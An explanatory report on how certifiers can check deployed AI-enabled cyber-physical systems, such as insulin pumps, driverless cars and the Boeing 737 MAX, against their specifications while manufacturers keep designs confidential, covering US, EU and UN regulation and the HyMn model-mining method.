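# Checking deployed AI-based cyber-physical systems against their specification without disclosing proprietary design

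## The deployed system, its specification and the two parties

A cyber-physical system is a physical process together with the software that senses and controls it. Examples include automated insulin pumps, driverless cars and aircraft flight controls. Before such a system goes on sale, a certifier (a regulator or an accredited body) judges whether it meets its specification, the description of intended behaviour on which the certificate is based. The manufacturer holds the detailed design and has commercial reasons to keep much of it secret. Once in use, the system can behave differently from what the certifier approved, and software that has learned its rules from data adds new ways for this to happen. A certifier checking the system in the field may therefore have to do so without ever seeing the full design.

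### An automated insulin pump

People with type 1 diabetes have lost the pancreatic cells that release insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An automated insulin pump, or artificial pancreas, partly replaces those cells. *Operational Safety Verification of AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lamrani, 2020), a doctoral thesis at Arizona State University, describes the control loop. Every five minutes, a glucose sensor sends a reading to a controller, which runs inside the pump or on a device connected to it wirelessly. The controller computes an insulin rate, the pump delivers the insulin, and the next reading reflects the body's response. The aim is to keep glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. Too much insulin can push glucose below that range, which can cause coma or death, while long periods above it damage the heart and blood vessels. In 2016, the US Food and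 Drug Administration approved the first "hybrid" pump of this kind, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which adjusts insulin automatically but still needs the patient to enter meals.

A controller for such a pump can be simple enough that its rules fit on half a page and a certifier can read them. One version in Lamrani's thesis delivers a fixed basal rate when glucose is at or below 120, a rate that depends on the current reading when glucose is between 120 and 180, and a fixed correction dose when it is 180 or higher.

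A learned component is harder to read, and it can sit at several points in the control loop. In a car, it might turn camera images into a list of obstacles or choose when to brake. *Toward Operational Safety Verification Via Hybrid Automata Mining Using I/O Traces* (Lamrani, Banerjee and Gupta, 2020) reports that in the 670G it estimates the patient's glucose 30 minutes ahead, and the pump stops delivering insulin if the estimate is low. If the estimate is wrongly low, the patient doesn't get insulin they need, and their glucose rises. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the patient's sensitivity to insulin, which changes with exercise, meals and mental state, and designers cannot reproduce all of those changes in advance.

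So the pump's behaviour can change even if nothing in it breaks. The patient may take up running, or the system may receive a combination of inputs that never occurred in training and for which nobody has worked out the correct output. Lamrani and colleagues call this the "no oracle" problem, where an oracle is the tester's reference for the correct output. A software update can replace the program that the certifier examined. Some systems also keep learning after they are sold, and an action that was harmless where the software first tried it can be dangerous elsewhere.

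### Specification, belief and behaviour

A system's behaviour can change without its documents being updated or the people around it knowing. Lamrani distinguishes what a system is designed to do, what its operator thinks it is doing and what it is actually doing, and treats any mismatch among them as itself a safety problem. The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-documented case of such a mismatch.

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them higher and further forward. As a result, when the nose was already pitched up steeply, engine thrust tended to pitch it up further. To counter this, Boeing added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabilizer at the tail to push the nose down. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the majority staff of the House Committee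 on Transportation and Infrastructure, reconstructs the history of MCAS from company records and interviews.

As first designed, MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees and activated only at higher speeds, in conditions airliners seldom meet. On 30 March 2016, Boeing's programme leaders approved a redesign that let it also activate at lower speeds and move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees. An international panel of aviation authorities later found that the certification plans still did not describe the extension to low speeds, so the specification no longer matched the aircraft.

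Pilots had even less information about MCAS. About three hours after the redesign won approval, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for permission to remove references to MCAS from the crew's operations manual. The FAA official agreed without knowing of the redesign, and the committee's staff could not establish whether the chief technical pilot knew of it. Inside Boeing, an engineer asked that June what would happen if the reading of the wing's angle to the airflow was faulty, and a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately.

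The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times while the pilots struggled to keep the nose up. The same kind of fault brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 the following March, and the two crashes killed 346 people. The day before the Lion Air crash, MCAS had misfired in the same way on the same aircraft's previous flight, and a third pilot in the cockpit told the crew which switches would cut power to the stabilizer. The captain's entry in the maintenance log left that out.

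Boeing disputes part of this history. It wrote to the committee that its employees had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers, by name and as a new system. The committee's staff accept that Boeing supplied information, including some that called MCAS new, but they object to how Boeing presented the system. Minutes from 2013 record a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing function, because emphasizing that it was new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. The international panel thought the FAA had received its information in fragments, spread across groups that had little contact with each other. On either account, a certifier can have many accurate documents about a function and still not understand what it does.

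Boeing's engineers wrote MCAS as a control law with set conditions for activation and set limits on movement, and the flight computer executed it without any machine learning. Lamrani, Banerjee and Gupta (2020) show it in the slides for a talk under the heading "AI-enabled CPS model", where CPS stands for cyber-physical system. The label fits only a very wide sense of AI, such as the one in Lamrani's thesis, which covers agents that follow a plain condition-action rule and so would include a thermostat. The case is still instructive because it shows that specification, belief and behaviour can differ even with conventional code, a problem that machine learning makes harder.

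### What the certifier needs and what the manufacturer guards

*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) describes certification as setting a clear standard for safety and reliability against which an independent authority can assess a system. It reviews 229 papers from 2015 to 2020. The proposals it reports include three properties from the FAA, which fairly summarise what any certifier wants to know: whether the behaviour the manufacturer has defined is the behaviour people want, whether the system as built follows that definition under foreseeable conditions, and whether everything in the system that the definition does not require is at least harmless. The FAA offered no checklist for these properties, and the reviewers found little sign that industry had adopted them.

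A reviewer can find the rules of hand-written software in its code. Tambon and colleagues argue that the specification of a learned component lies in its data and learning process, so they judged most of the older standards inapplicable. A learned component may also work exactly as its developers trained it to, but not as they intended.

The certifier would therefore like to examine more than it used to, including much of what the manufacturer guards most closely. This includes the control law, which is the rule that turns readings into actions, such as the formula for calculating an insulin rate from a glucose reading. It also includes the parameters, which are the thresholds and gains in that rule and the weights in any learned component. Training data are expensive to collect, and for a medical device they consist of patients' records, so disclosing them raises privacy concerns as well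 as competitive ones. The source code reveals the control law, often the parameters, and any faults. Skysong Innovations, which licenses inventions from Arizona State University, advertises a certification tool as keeping internal system parameters confidential and so preserving the manufacturer's competitive edge.

Companies can also have worse motives for secrecy. Lamrani suggests that manufacturers may hide how components work when no accepted method exists yet to verify them, and cites Volkswagen, whose software let cars pass emissions tests improperly. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is protecting an invention or hiding a defect.

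A check that uses only operating records still needs the manufacturer to state what the system should have done. Lamrani and colleagues assume that the manufacturer supplies a certified reference model, or documents from which the certifier can derive one. For the pump, they suggest combining an FAA-approved patient simulator with the pump's control logic. That would make a good reference model, but it would disclose the control law, the first item on the manufacturer's list, to the certifier.

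A certificate issued before sale does not settle whether the deployed system meets its specification. Testing can show that errors exist but not that they are absent, and *Toward Operational Safety Verification of AI-Enabled CPS (Student Abstract)* (2020) adds that in systems this complex, some hazards are not even discovered during design and testing, let alone fully tested. The certificate also covers only one version of the software, under one model of the patient or the road and certain assumptions about the person in charge. Any of these can change or prove wrong after sale. For example, the glucose models behind artificial pancreases leave out much of human behaviour, including physical activity and mental state.

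### A thermostat with two modes

To compare a deployed system with its specification, a certifier needs both in comparable forms. A thermostat is enough to explain the three notions that recur.

A trace is a time-stamped record of a system's inputs and outputs during operation. For a thermostat, it could be a table of times, temperatures and heater states. For the insulin pump, it would hold glucose readings and insulin rates. Lamrani's traces can also include quantities that no sensor measures, such as the insulin concentration in the fluid between cells. These values come from a simulation of the patient, so their accuracy depends on the accuracy of the simulation.

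A hybrid automaton is a model that combines discrete modes with continuous motion. It has a set of modes, an equation of motion within each mode, and for each permitted switch a guard, the condition under which the switch occurs. It may also have resets, which change a variable's value at the moment of switching. Lamrani gives this example, in which x is the temperature:

| Mode | Equation of motion | Temperature if the mode never ended | Guard |
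|---|---|---|---|
| OFF | dx/dt = −x | falls towards 0 | switch to ON when x ≤ 70 |
| ON | dx/dt = −x + 100 | rises towards 100 | switch to OFF when x ≥ 80 |

There is no reset because the temperature does not jump when the heater turns on. Suppose the system starts in OFF at x = 75. The temperature then follows 75e^(−t) and reaches 70 after about 0.07 units of time. The heater turns on, and the temperature follows 100 − 30e^(−t) until it reaches 80 after another 0.41 units. The heater turns off, the temperature takes 0.13 units to fall back to 70, and the cycle repeats.

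The reach set contains all states that a model can enter from given starting conditions. For the thermostat starting at 75, it is every temperature from 70 to 80. If the unsafe set (the states that the system must never enter) is everything above 85, the specified thermostat is safe. For the pump, Lamrani's unsafe sets are glucose above 180 and below 60, although in the same thesis dangerously low glucose begins at 70. A pump that let a patient's glucose fall to 65 would pass with a lower limit of 60 but fail with one of 70.

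The thermostat's reach set follows directly from its guards. When several variables interact, the reach set usually cannot be calculated exactly, so software computes a larger set that contains it. If this larger set does not overlap the unsafe set, the model is safe. If it does, the model may still be safe, because the overlap may contain only states the model cannot reach.

Small changes to the example reproduce the problems of the pump and the aircraft. As Lamrani points out, a real controller reads its sensor at intervals, so it switches slightly late. With a reading every 0.01 units, the temperature can fall to 69.3 and rise to 80.2. Conformance means agreement with the specification model within a stated tolerance, so whether this controller still conforms depends on the tolerance. If an update moves the upper guard from 80 to 90, the reach set enters the unsafe region above 85, even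 though both equations are unchanged. If the software stays the same but an open window makes heat escape twice as fast, the equation in mode ON becomes dx/dt = −2x + 100. The heater still comes on at 70 as specified, but the temperature keeps falling towards 50.

Suppose the manufacturer hands over an accurate trace of one full cycle. This establishes only that the thermostat kept the temperature between 70 and 80 for that cycle, with the window shut. But the trace reveals the entire design, because anyone can read both guards off the turning points and, with a little curve-fitting, work out the constants in both equations. Any method of checking a deployed system has to address what its evidence establishes and what it reveals, and both are harder to determine for an insulin pump or a car.

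## What regulators may demand after deployment and what manufacturers may keep confidential

Manufacturers usually rely on legal rather than technical means to protect their secrets. They show the certifier their confidential material, and the law forbids the certifier to pass it on. The certifier can in principle examine the control law, the training data and the test records. How much it actually sees, and whether it sees anything new once the product is on sale, varies widely between sectors.

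### Medical devices

In the United States, manufacturers of the riskiest medical devices need premarket approval from the FDA, for which they submit evidence that the device is safe and effective. Many other devices need only a premarket notification, known as a 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness ordinarily needs a new submission. This is awkward for software that learns from data, because a manufacturer that wanted to retrain a pump's glucose predictor twice a year might have to go back to the FDA each time.

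In December 2022, Congress allowed manufacturers to submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device (21 U.S.C. § 360e–4). Once the FDA has authorised the plan, changes consistent with it need no further application or notification. The device must also be safe and effective without any of the changes, so a manufacturer cannot rely on later improvements to get it onto the market.

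The agency's advice on writing such a plan is in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The plan should have three parts:

- a description of modifications, which lists each intended change, the reason for it and the performance the manufacturer expects afterwards;
- a modification protocol, which sets out how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, test the result against criteria fixed in advance and release the update;
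- an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will limit the risks.

A pump maker might want to retrain its 30-minute glucose predictor on records from more patients. Its plan might keep the sensor inputs and intended use unchanged, reserve a test set of patients whose records were not used in training, and set a maximum error, with a stricter limit for low readings. If the retrained predictor meets both limits, the manufacturer documents the result and ships the update. If the manufacturer ships a predictor that misses either limit, the device has deviated from its plan and generally counts as "adulterated and misbranded" under federal law. The FDA can then seize it or seek an injunction.

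Retraining on new data of the same kind is the simplest change to plan for. The FDA also accepts some new inputs, such as readings from another make of sensor, and some changes in use, such as better performance for a particular group of patients within the originally approved population. Every change must stay within the device's intended use. The agency wants a short list of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, along with how often updates will come and whether all devices will receive the same one. It will consider plans under which software updates itself without human review, though it suggests that manufacturers limit how far these updates can go. If each pump adapted to its own patient, every pump would soon run a different version, and testing one would provide little evidence about the others.

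FDA's August 2025 edition of the same guidance keeps the three parts. Healthcare Dive reports that the agency has already authorised plans in all three of its main review routes.

Under a plan of this kind, the manufacturer keeps in its own quality records the test results it would otherwise send to the FDA before each significant update. If it later applies to make some other change, it has to summarise the updates it has made, but the FDA does not intend to review their adequacy again. The agency therefore approves a procedure and relies on the manufacturer to follow it. The pass criteria are the most important part of the plan because they are the last thing the agency assesses before the software changes.

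Other duties apply after sale whether or not there is a plan. Manufacturers must run a quality system, which since February 2026 has had to follow the international standard ISO 13485, and makers of devices with premarket approval send the FDA periodic reports. Under federal rules on adverse events, a manufacturer normally has 30 days to report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused, or a malfunction that could cause one if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if the hazard needs urgent action. These rules work well for alerting the agency to harm but less well for revealing gradual drift. A glucose predictor that starts reading slightly low could do harm for months without anyone seeing an event to report. The FDA can write a stricter duty into a change control plan, because the statute lets it require notification when a device fails to function as intended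 under the plan.

Manufacturers are protected mainly by section 301(j) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which bars officials from revealing trade secrets about a method or process that they learned through their powers under the Act, with exceptions such as disclosure to the courts. The FDA recommends that its public summaries describe the planned changes, the test methods and the performance an update must reach, without trade secrets or confidential commercial information. A hospital can find out that a pump's software may change and what tests it has to pass, but not how the software calculates a dose.

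### Road vehicles

In the EU, Japan and many other countries, an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, based largely on technical regulations that governments agree on at the United Nations. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads while the driver attends to something else. The manufacturer must give the authority's technical service a formal description of the system, including its limits and safety concept. It may keep the more sensitive analysis but must open it for inspection, for instance at its engineering site, so inspectors can read it without taking a copy. It must keep the analysis available for ten years after production of that type ends.

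The inspectors also audit the company's safety management system, meaning the processes by which it designs and tests the automated system and monitors it in use. The manufacturer must monitor incidents on the road and report critical ones to the approval authority. A recorder in the car makes a timestamped entry when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over or begins an emergency manoeuvre. This trace contains little about the speeds and distances that led to each change of mode, so nobody could work out the guards from it as they could from the thermostat's temperatures. The lack of detail protects the design well but also limits how thoroughly the system's behaviour can be checked.

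Under UN Regulation No. 156, which covers software updates, the manufacturer gives the software relevant to a type approval an identification number, called an RXSWIN, and must change it when an update requires the authority to extend or renew the approval. The manufacturer also keeps a register of the software versions each number covers, with data for checking that nobody has altered them. If a vehicle uses these numbers, an inspector can read them electronically and compare them with the approval. The comparison shows which version the car reports without revealing any code. Remote attestation is meant to check whether the car is actually running that version.

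EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 covers vehicles with no driver. It combines tests with an audit of the safety management system and requires manufacturers to report on the vehicles in service. Reportable occurrences include operation outside the system's operational design domain, meaning the conditions for which the manufacturer designed it. A certifier can use these reports to find a mismatch between specification and behaviour before anyone is hurt. EU law also provides for emissions checks on cars already in use.

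The United States has no type approval for cars. Manufacturers themselves certify that a vehicle meets federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates when it suspects a defect. To learn about automated systems, NHTSA issued a Standing General Order in 2021 that requires companies to report certain crashes in which such a system was active at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. Under the June 2025 amendment, they have five days to report the more serious ones.

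NHTSA publishes the crash reports, but a company can claim confidentiality for the version of the automated system, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, and the written account of what happened. The agency still receives all three. They are the most useful items in the report for an outsider checking whether a car met its specification. Without them, a reader can't tell whether two crashes involved the same software, or whether the manufacturer had ever claimed that the car could handle that road. Crash counts are also hard to interpret without the distance driven, which the reports omit.

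### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 instead sets one set of duties for "high-risk" AI systems across many industries. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as screening job applicants, or because it is a safety component of a product that already needs third-party assessment under EU law. An insulin pump with a learned predictor would normally be high-risk for the second reason.

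Article 72 requires the provider, the Act's term for the company that puts the system on the market, to monitor the system throughout its life. The provider must actively collect and analyse performance data, from users or other sources, so that it can judge whether the system still complies with the Act. It must follow a written plan that forms part of the technical documentation. This monitoring should catch problems such as a drifting glucose predictor. The provider does this work itself, and the authority sees the results if it asks for them or if a serious incident triggers a report. For medical devices, the Act's own incident reports cover only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already covers injuries.

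Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that police products on sale, a right to full access to the provider's documentation and to the data it used for training, validation and testing, including remote access where appropriate. They can obtain source code only if they give reasons, the code is necessary for judging whether the system complies, and testing and auditing based on the data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient. Similarly, accredited assessors who examine a system before sale can ask for the trained model and its parameters only when other reasonable means have failed.

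Under this legal order of steps, authorities normally rely on outside evidence and request code only as a last resort. Better methods for testing a system from data and records would therefore make it harder for an authority to justify asking for the code. However, training data come early in the order, and a manufacturer may guard them as closely as its source code.

Article 78 requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect confidential information, including source code and trade secrets. Authorities may request only data strictly necessary for their task, must secure what they receive and must delete it when they no longer need it. Deletion limits the damage from a leak, but it could leave an authority with no earlier data to compare against if it re-examines the system years later.

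The Act also allows predetermined changes. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment and recorded in its documentation do not count as a substantial modification, so they need no new assessment. As in the United States, the certifier has to judge a range of systems that don't exist yet.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), it moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as the pump. A pump maker's duties after sale therefore still come from medical device law at the end of 2026.

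Cars and aircraft fall largely outside the scheme. The Act lists motor vehicles and unmanned aircraft in a section of its first annex. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to that section, and Articles 72, 74 and 78 are not among them. Crewed aircraft are not on the list. The Act instead amends the vehicle and aviation laws so that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under them. Until it does, certifiers of driverless cars depend on the type-approval rules, and certifiers of flight controllers on aviation law.

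### What evaluators do with their access

A right to see source code does not mean that anyone will read it. For *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues interviewed 18 people who work in certification about what happens in practice. The interviewees came from 14 organisations in seven countries and included developers, evaluators, people who oversee evaluators and one policymaker. Ten worked with Common Criteria, an international standard for the security of products such as operating systems, firewalls and smart cards, and eight worked with DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software. Each interview lasted 30 to 40 minutes, and the researchers compared the answers with the standards and with 13 published papers.

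Several private-sector interviewees told Ferreira and colleagues that security vendors usually gave evaluators whatever they considered relevant, including source code, although the researchers had heard before the study that these companies guard their code closely. Aerospace companies were more guarded, even though evaluators have a stronger legal position there. DO-178C entitles evaluators to all the evidence the developer produces, and one interviewee said that a company that withholds it will not get its certificate. In practice, aerospace vendors showed only small samples of source code, at their own sites, or refused access and let evaluators run tests on inputs and outputs instead. The researchers could not tell whether judgements based on this partial evidence were less sound.

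Most of the Common Criteria evaluators preferred not to use code or other implementation material even when they could. The reasons come mainly from one person, the policymaker, who said that source-code review was risky for vendors, slow and expensive for laboratories, and gave little confidence because different reviewers reached inconsistent results. Common Criteria has therefore been moving towards fixed sets of tests for each type of product. The aircraft specialists, however, thought that safety properties could be assessed quite objectively in code, for example by measuring how much of it the tests exercise, and they had regular meetings and training to keep evaluators consistent.

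This study is small and cautions against generalising from two standards. It also predates most attempts to certify machine learning. Even so, the policymaker's objection probably applies more strongly to a learned component. Reviewers can debate whether a line of C is correct, but they would find little to debate in a million weights and would have to rely on tests anyway.

### The strengths of confidential inspection, and its limits

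The main advantage of the ordinary arrangement is that an inspector with the code can find a fault that no test triggered, such as one in a branch of the control law that runs only when two sensors disagree. Someone who had read all of the MCAS code to check how it handled such a disagreement could have seen that it relied on one sensor at a time. No amount of normal flight data would have shown this, because the function rarely activated. Inspection can also explain why a system fails, which a test of inputs and outputs often cannot.

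But the certifier has to know what to look for. One of the aircraft developers that Ferreira and colleagues interviewed said that evaluators struggle to keep up with the industry because they take no part in development, and that developers often have to teach them about newer methods before asking them to accept the results. In such cases, the company that produced the evidence also teaches the certifier how to read it. Evaluators also have limited time. Aircraft evaluators make about three visits a year to a project that takes three to five years. A Common Criteria evaluation takes about a year and often begins after the product is finished, when a sale depends on the certificate and it is hard to suggest a new design.

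Outsiders have to trust the certifier's discretion and judgement. Under Common Criteria, the vendor chooses the laboratory, and critics say this rewards cheap or lenient laboratories. Confidentiality makes leniency harder to detect. An interviewee who oversaw laboratories said that without the design evidence, a sound argument and an unsound one can look the same to an overseer. Patients and drivers cannot be expected to tell them apart either.

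A certificate covers only one version of the software. Ferreira and colleagues found that evaluators reuse old evidence for small changes but ask for full recertification after major ones, and that developers complain about the cost and delay. One evaluator said that a certified security product could keep its certificate for two years before re-evaluation. They also quote official advice that a product already certified with a vulnerable version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, did not have to be recertified. One developer said that some teams now build new versions daily or even hourly.

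Software that learns can also drift between updates. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), part of a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, holds that developers should have to keep showing that a system is trustworthy for as long as it is in use. It cites a submission from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, which argued that audits before release may miss how a system behaves in a particular setting. A confidential file compiled before release cannot include records of the system in use.

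### Certificates that change with the system

In *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022) propose replacing the single certification decision with a series of decisions. Their certificate lists permitted pairs of use and context, such as "deliver parcels" and "in suburbs", and the certifier revises the list as evidence accumulates. They compare this with FDA drug testing, which starts with small, closely supervised groups and widens use as results come in. The analogy is limited because a drug's molecule stays the same after approval, while an autonomous system can change.

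Testing would have three stages, and a system could return to an earlier one. In early-phase testing, engineers model the system and its surroundings, if possible before they write any code. In transitional testing, they try the system in realistic but controlled conditions and look for situations where it fails. In confirmatory testing, the system goes into real use within its permitted contexts, at first under heavy monitoring. This stage is also meant to reveal cases where the system does exactly what its designers specified but users turn out to want something else.

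Bakirtzis and colleagues illustrate the idea with a delivery drone that must land on the spot if it loses its wireless connection. The danger is that it lands on a delivery robot working in the same streets. They model the streets as a grid with two unknowns: p₁, the probability that the drone loses its connection, and p₂, the probability that it gets it back. The requirement is

¬Crash U Goal,

where U stands for "until", so that the drone must not share a landing spot with the robot at any point before it delivers the parcel. For given values of p₁ and p₂, software computes the flight policy with the best chance of meeting the requirement.

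At first, the designer knows little, so they assume that the two probabilities are equal. On that assumption, the drone completes its mission safely at least 93% of the time. If later tests show that the probabilities differ, the designer recalculates with both and might restrict the drone to places where p₁ is no higher than 0.15. Suburbs might meet that limit, but a city might not, because concrete blocks the signal. The designer could then fit a better radio, ask for more signal towers or let the drone land on rooftops. If safe rooftops are available, the drone has a policy that succeeds whatever the two probabilities are, although it may have to wait a long time for the robot to move.

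The limit on p₁ is useful to a certifier who cannot see the design, because anyone with a log of the drone's connections can estimate how often it loses the signal in a district and compare the estimate with 0.15, without knowing how the drone plans its route. If the estimate is too high, the permission for that district lapses, even if there has been no crash. A one-time certificate has no such check, and reporting rules triggered by a collision apply only after one has happened.

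The proposal is not yet ready for practical use. The example is a simulation of two robots on a grid, and the 93% figure describes the model, so it applies to a real drone only as far as the model is accurate. Bakirtzis and colleagues argue that the model can stay small because testing covers what it leaves out, but they do not show this for anything as complicated as a car in traffic. They acknowledge that developers, regulators and users would struggle to agree on requirements, that engineers lack good methods for tracing an AI system's misbehaviour back to a requirement, and that legislators would have to write the stages into law. The interviews by Ferreira and colleagues suggest further obstacles. Vendors already resent the cost of recertification, and an evaluator who helps shape a design from the start may struggle to judge it independently at the end.

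A certifier would also need new evidence each time the system changed. In *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications*, Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2023) argue that for machine learning this evidence has to cover the training data, the training process and the behaviour of the finished model, and that certificates must stay current as the model changes. They tested their scheme by checking whether a malware detector could withstand inputs that an attacker had disguised. The training data passed because the check found no planted samples. The training process failed because it included neither of the two techniques that the scheme required for hardening a model. The model also failed, missing every disguised attack.

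Testing the finished model was enough to show that the detector was unfit, and it required no access to the design. Inspecting the training code revealed a likely reason and a way to repair the program. It is debatable whether a certifier also needs to know the reason, since finding it means seeing the training process and data, and under dynamic certification it would mean seeing them again after every significant change. Bakirtzis and colleagues do not discuss trade secrets, but their early-phase model would also include details such as the error rate of each perception module, often before the product exists. A manufacturer that tolerates one confidential inspection may well object to repeated ones. It would have less reason to object if the certifier could base the repeated checks on records of what the system does in use.

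## Learning a model of the deployed system from its recorded inputs and outputs

An insulin pump's log lists glucose readings and insulin doses but not the rules that connect them. To compare the pump with its specification model, a certifier first has to turn the log into an operational model, a step known as model mining. Lamrani, Banerjee and Gupta described their first model-mining algorithm in *HyMn* (2018). It works on linear systems, in which each rate of change is a weighted sum of the variables plus a constant. A later version, N-HyMn, also handles non-linear systems.

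An early use of HyMn was fitting an insulin pump to its user. In a simulation in Lamrani's thesis, using parameters mined for one patient instead of population averages reduced insulin by 5.29% for the same glucose profile. A certifier can use the same algorithm because it produces a hybrid automaton that models what the controller and patient actually did.

### How HyMn builds an automaton

HyMn first cuts each trace where the controller seems to change mode. It calculates the output's rate of change and cuts at every sharp peak. For example, if the insulin rate jumps from 5 to 50, the peak is easy to find.

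HyMn then groups the segments between the cuts into modes. Segments with the same constant insulin rate belong to the same mode. Where the rate varies, HyMn looks for a formula that gives the rate from the sensor readings, and merges segments that share a formula.

It finds the formula by least squares. The assumed relationship is

v = HD + w,

where v is a column of observed values, here insulin rates. H is a table with a row for each observation and a column for each predictor, such as glucose, plus a column of ones for the constant. D holds the unknown coefficients, and w is random noise. The estimate is

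D̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀv,

where ᵀ swaps rows and columns and ⁻¹ denotes the matrix inverse. These coefficients make the sum of squared differences between v and HD as small as possible. For example, glucose readings of 140, 150 and 160 with insulin rates of 114.75, 119.75 and 124.75 give a coefficient of 0.5 on glucose and a constant of 44.75.

If the noise is normally distributed, independent from one reading to the next and of constant variance σ², the estimator has the smallest variance possible for an unbiased estimator, a limit called the Cramér–Rao bound. HyMn also uses the related Fisher information matrix, HᵀH/σ², to decide which predictors to keep. The estimator fails if one column of H is a linear combination of the others, because HᵀH then has no inverse and many sets of coefficients fit equally well.

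HyMn uses the same estimator to fit the equations of motion separately in each mode. Here v contains rates of change, such as how fast glucose is falling.

To find the guards, HyMn collects the readings at every switch between the same two modes. A variable that has the same value each time probably triggers the switch. If glucose, for example, was falling whenever it reached that value, the guard is "at or below that value"; if it was rising, "at or above". HyMn discards a variable that rose at some switches and fell at others. A guard can also combine several variables, such as the positions of two cars.

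HyMn tests the finished automaton on traces it did not learn from. The measure is the root mean square error,

RMSE = √(Σ(x̂ₜ − xₜ)² / T),

where xₜ is the recorded output at time t, x̂ₜ is the model's output at that time, T is the number of time points and the sum runs over all of them. The result has the same units as the output, so for a pump it is in units of insulin per hour. If the error is too high, HyMn takes in more traces and fits the model again. The US patent on the method, *Systems and methods for hybrid automata mining from input-output traces* (2021), describes repeating this until the error is close to zero.

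### A simulated pancreas

Lamrani tried HyMn on an artificial pancreas simulated in software, where the correct rules were available for comparison. The controller followed the three rules outlined earlier, one for each mode:

| Mode | Insulin rate (G = glucose) | Specified glucose range | Mined glucose range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basal | 5 | up to 120 | up to 118.07 |
| Braking | 0.5G + 44.75 | 120 to 180 | 118.07 to 177.1 |
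| Correction bolus | 50 | 180 and above | above 177.1 |

The trace had 11 segments, so HyMn began with 11 candidate modes. The insulin rate was constant in seven of them, at 50 in three and 5 in four. It varied in the other four, and least squares gave the same formula for each: insulin rate = 0.5 × glucose + 44.75. HyMn therefore reduced the 11 candidates to three modes and recovered the specified control law exactly, using only the trace, as with the thermostat.

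Both mined thresholds are about 1.6% below the specified 120 and 180 mg/dL. The trace included four switches from braking to basal, three at a glucose reading of 118.07 and one at 113.14. Glucose was falling each time, and HyMn took the highest of the four readings as the threshold. It dropped insulin from the guard because insulin was rising at some of the switches and falling at others. Late switching like the thermostat's would make the mined thresholds too low when glucose is falling. HyMn can also only place a threshold somewhere between the first reading past it and the one before, which are 5 mg/dL apart if readings come every five minutes and glucose falls by 1 mg/dL a minute. However, Lamrani reports the same thresholds for rising glucose, where a late switch should give readings above 120 and 180.

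The mined model also has a direct switch from basal to correction bolus, which is not in the specification and which the thesis does not discuss. A certifier who found this in a real pump would have to ask whether the pump had an undocumented rule or glucose had jumped between two readings.

The recovered law is odd. As written, it delivers about 105 when glucose is 120 and 135 when glucose is 180, which is more than twice the correction bolus. With a minus sign, it would deliver about 15 to 45 and fit between the other two modes, so the plus may be a misprint, although it also appears in the patent. Model mining recovers whatever rule produced the data, so someone still has to judge whether the rule makes sense.

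HyMn worked less well for the patient's body. The simulation used the Bergman minimal model, a standard set of equations from 1979 for glucose, insulin in the blood plasma and insulin in the fluid between cells. These equations are non-linear, so Lamrani replaced them with a linear approximation for small changes. HyMn was given the form of the equations and had to estimate only the coefficients. Even so, it could not estimate a term that drifts over time, and Lamrani added that term back at every time step. At least one fitted coefficient has the wrong sign. A small rise in the insulin between cells should slightly speed up its own removal, which means a small negative coefficient, but the fit gives +45.84. The learned and original models still reached largely the same states, though it is hard to tell how much of that agreement came from the fit.

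### Gradual changes and N-HyMn

HyMn did badly on records from a real pump, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G. Lamrani found that this pump can change mode smoothly, and that changes in the patient or the surroundings can alter the signals while the mode stays the same. HyMn therefore missed real mode changes and reported false ones.

N-HyMn looks for a change in the overall pattern of readings instead of a single jump. It slides two adjacent windows along the trace and compares their contents using the Pearson divergence:

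PE = ½ ∫ p′(Y) (p(Y)/p′(Y) − 1)² dY.

Here Y is a short run of consecutive readings, p(Y) is the probability density of such a run in the first window, and p′(Y) is its density in the second. The score is zero if the two distributions match and grows as they differ more. Suppose the insulin rate is always either low or high, and is low for 80% of the first window but 50% of the second. A sum then replaces the integral, and the score is ½[0.5(0.8/0.5 − 1)² + 0.5(0.2/0.5 − 1)²] = 0.18.

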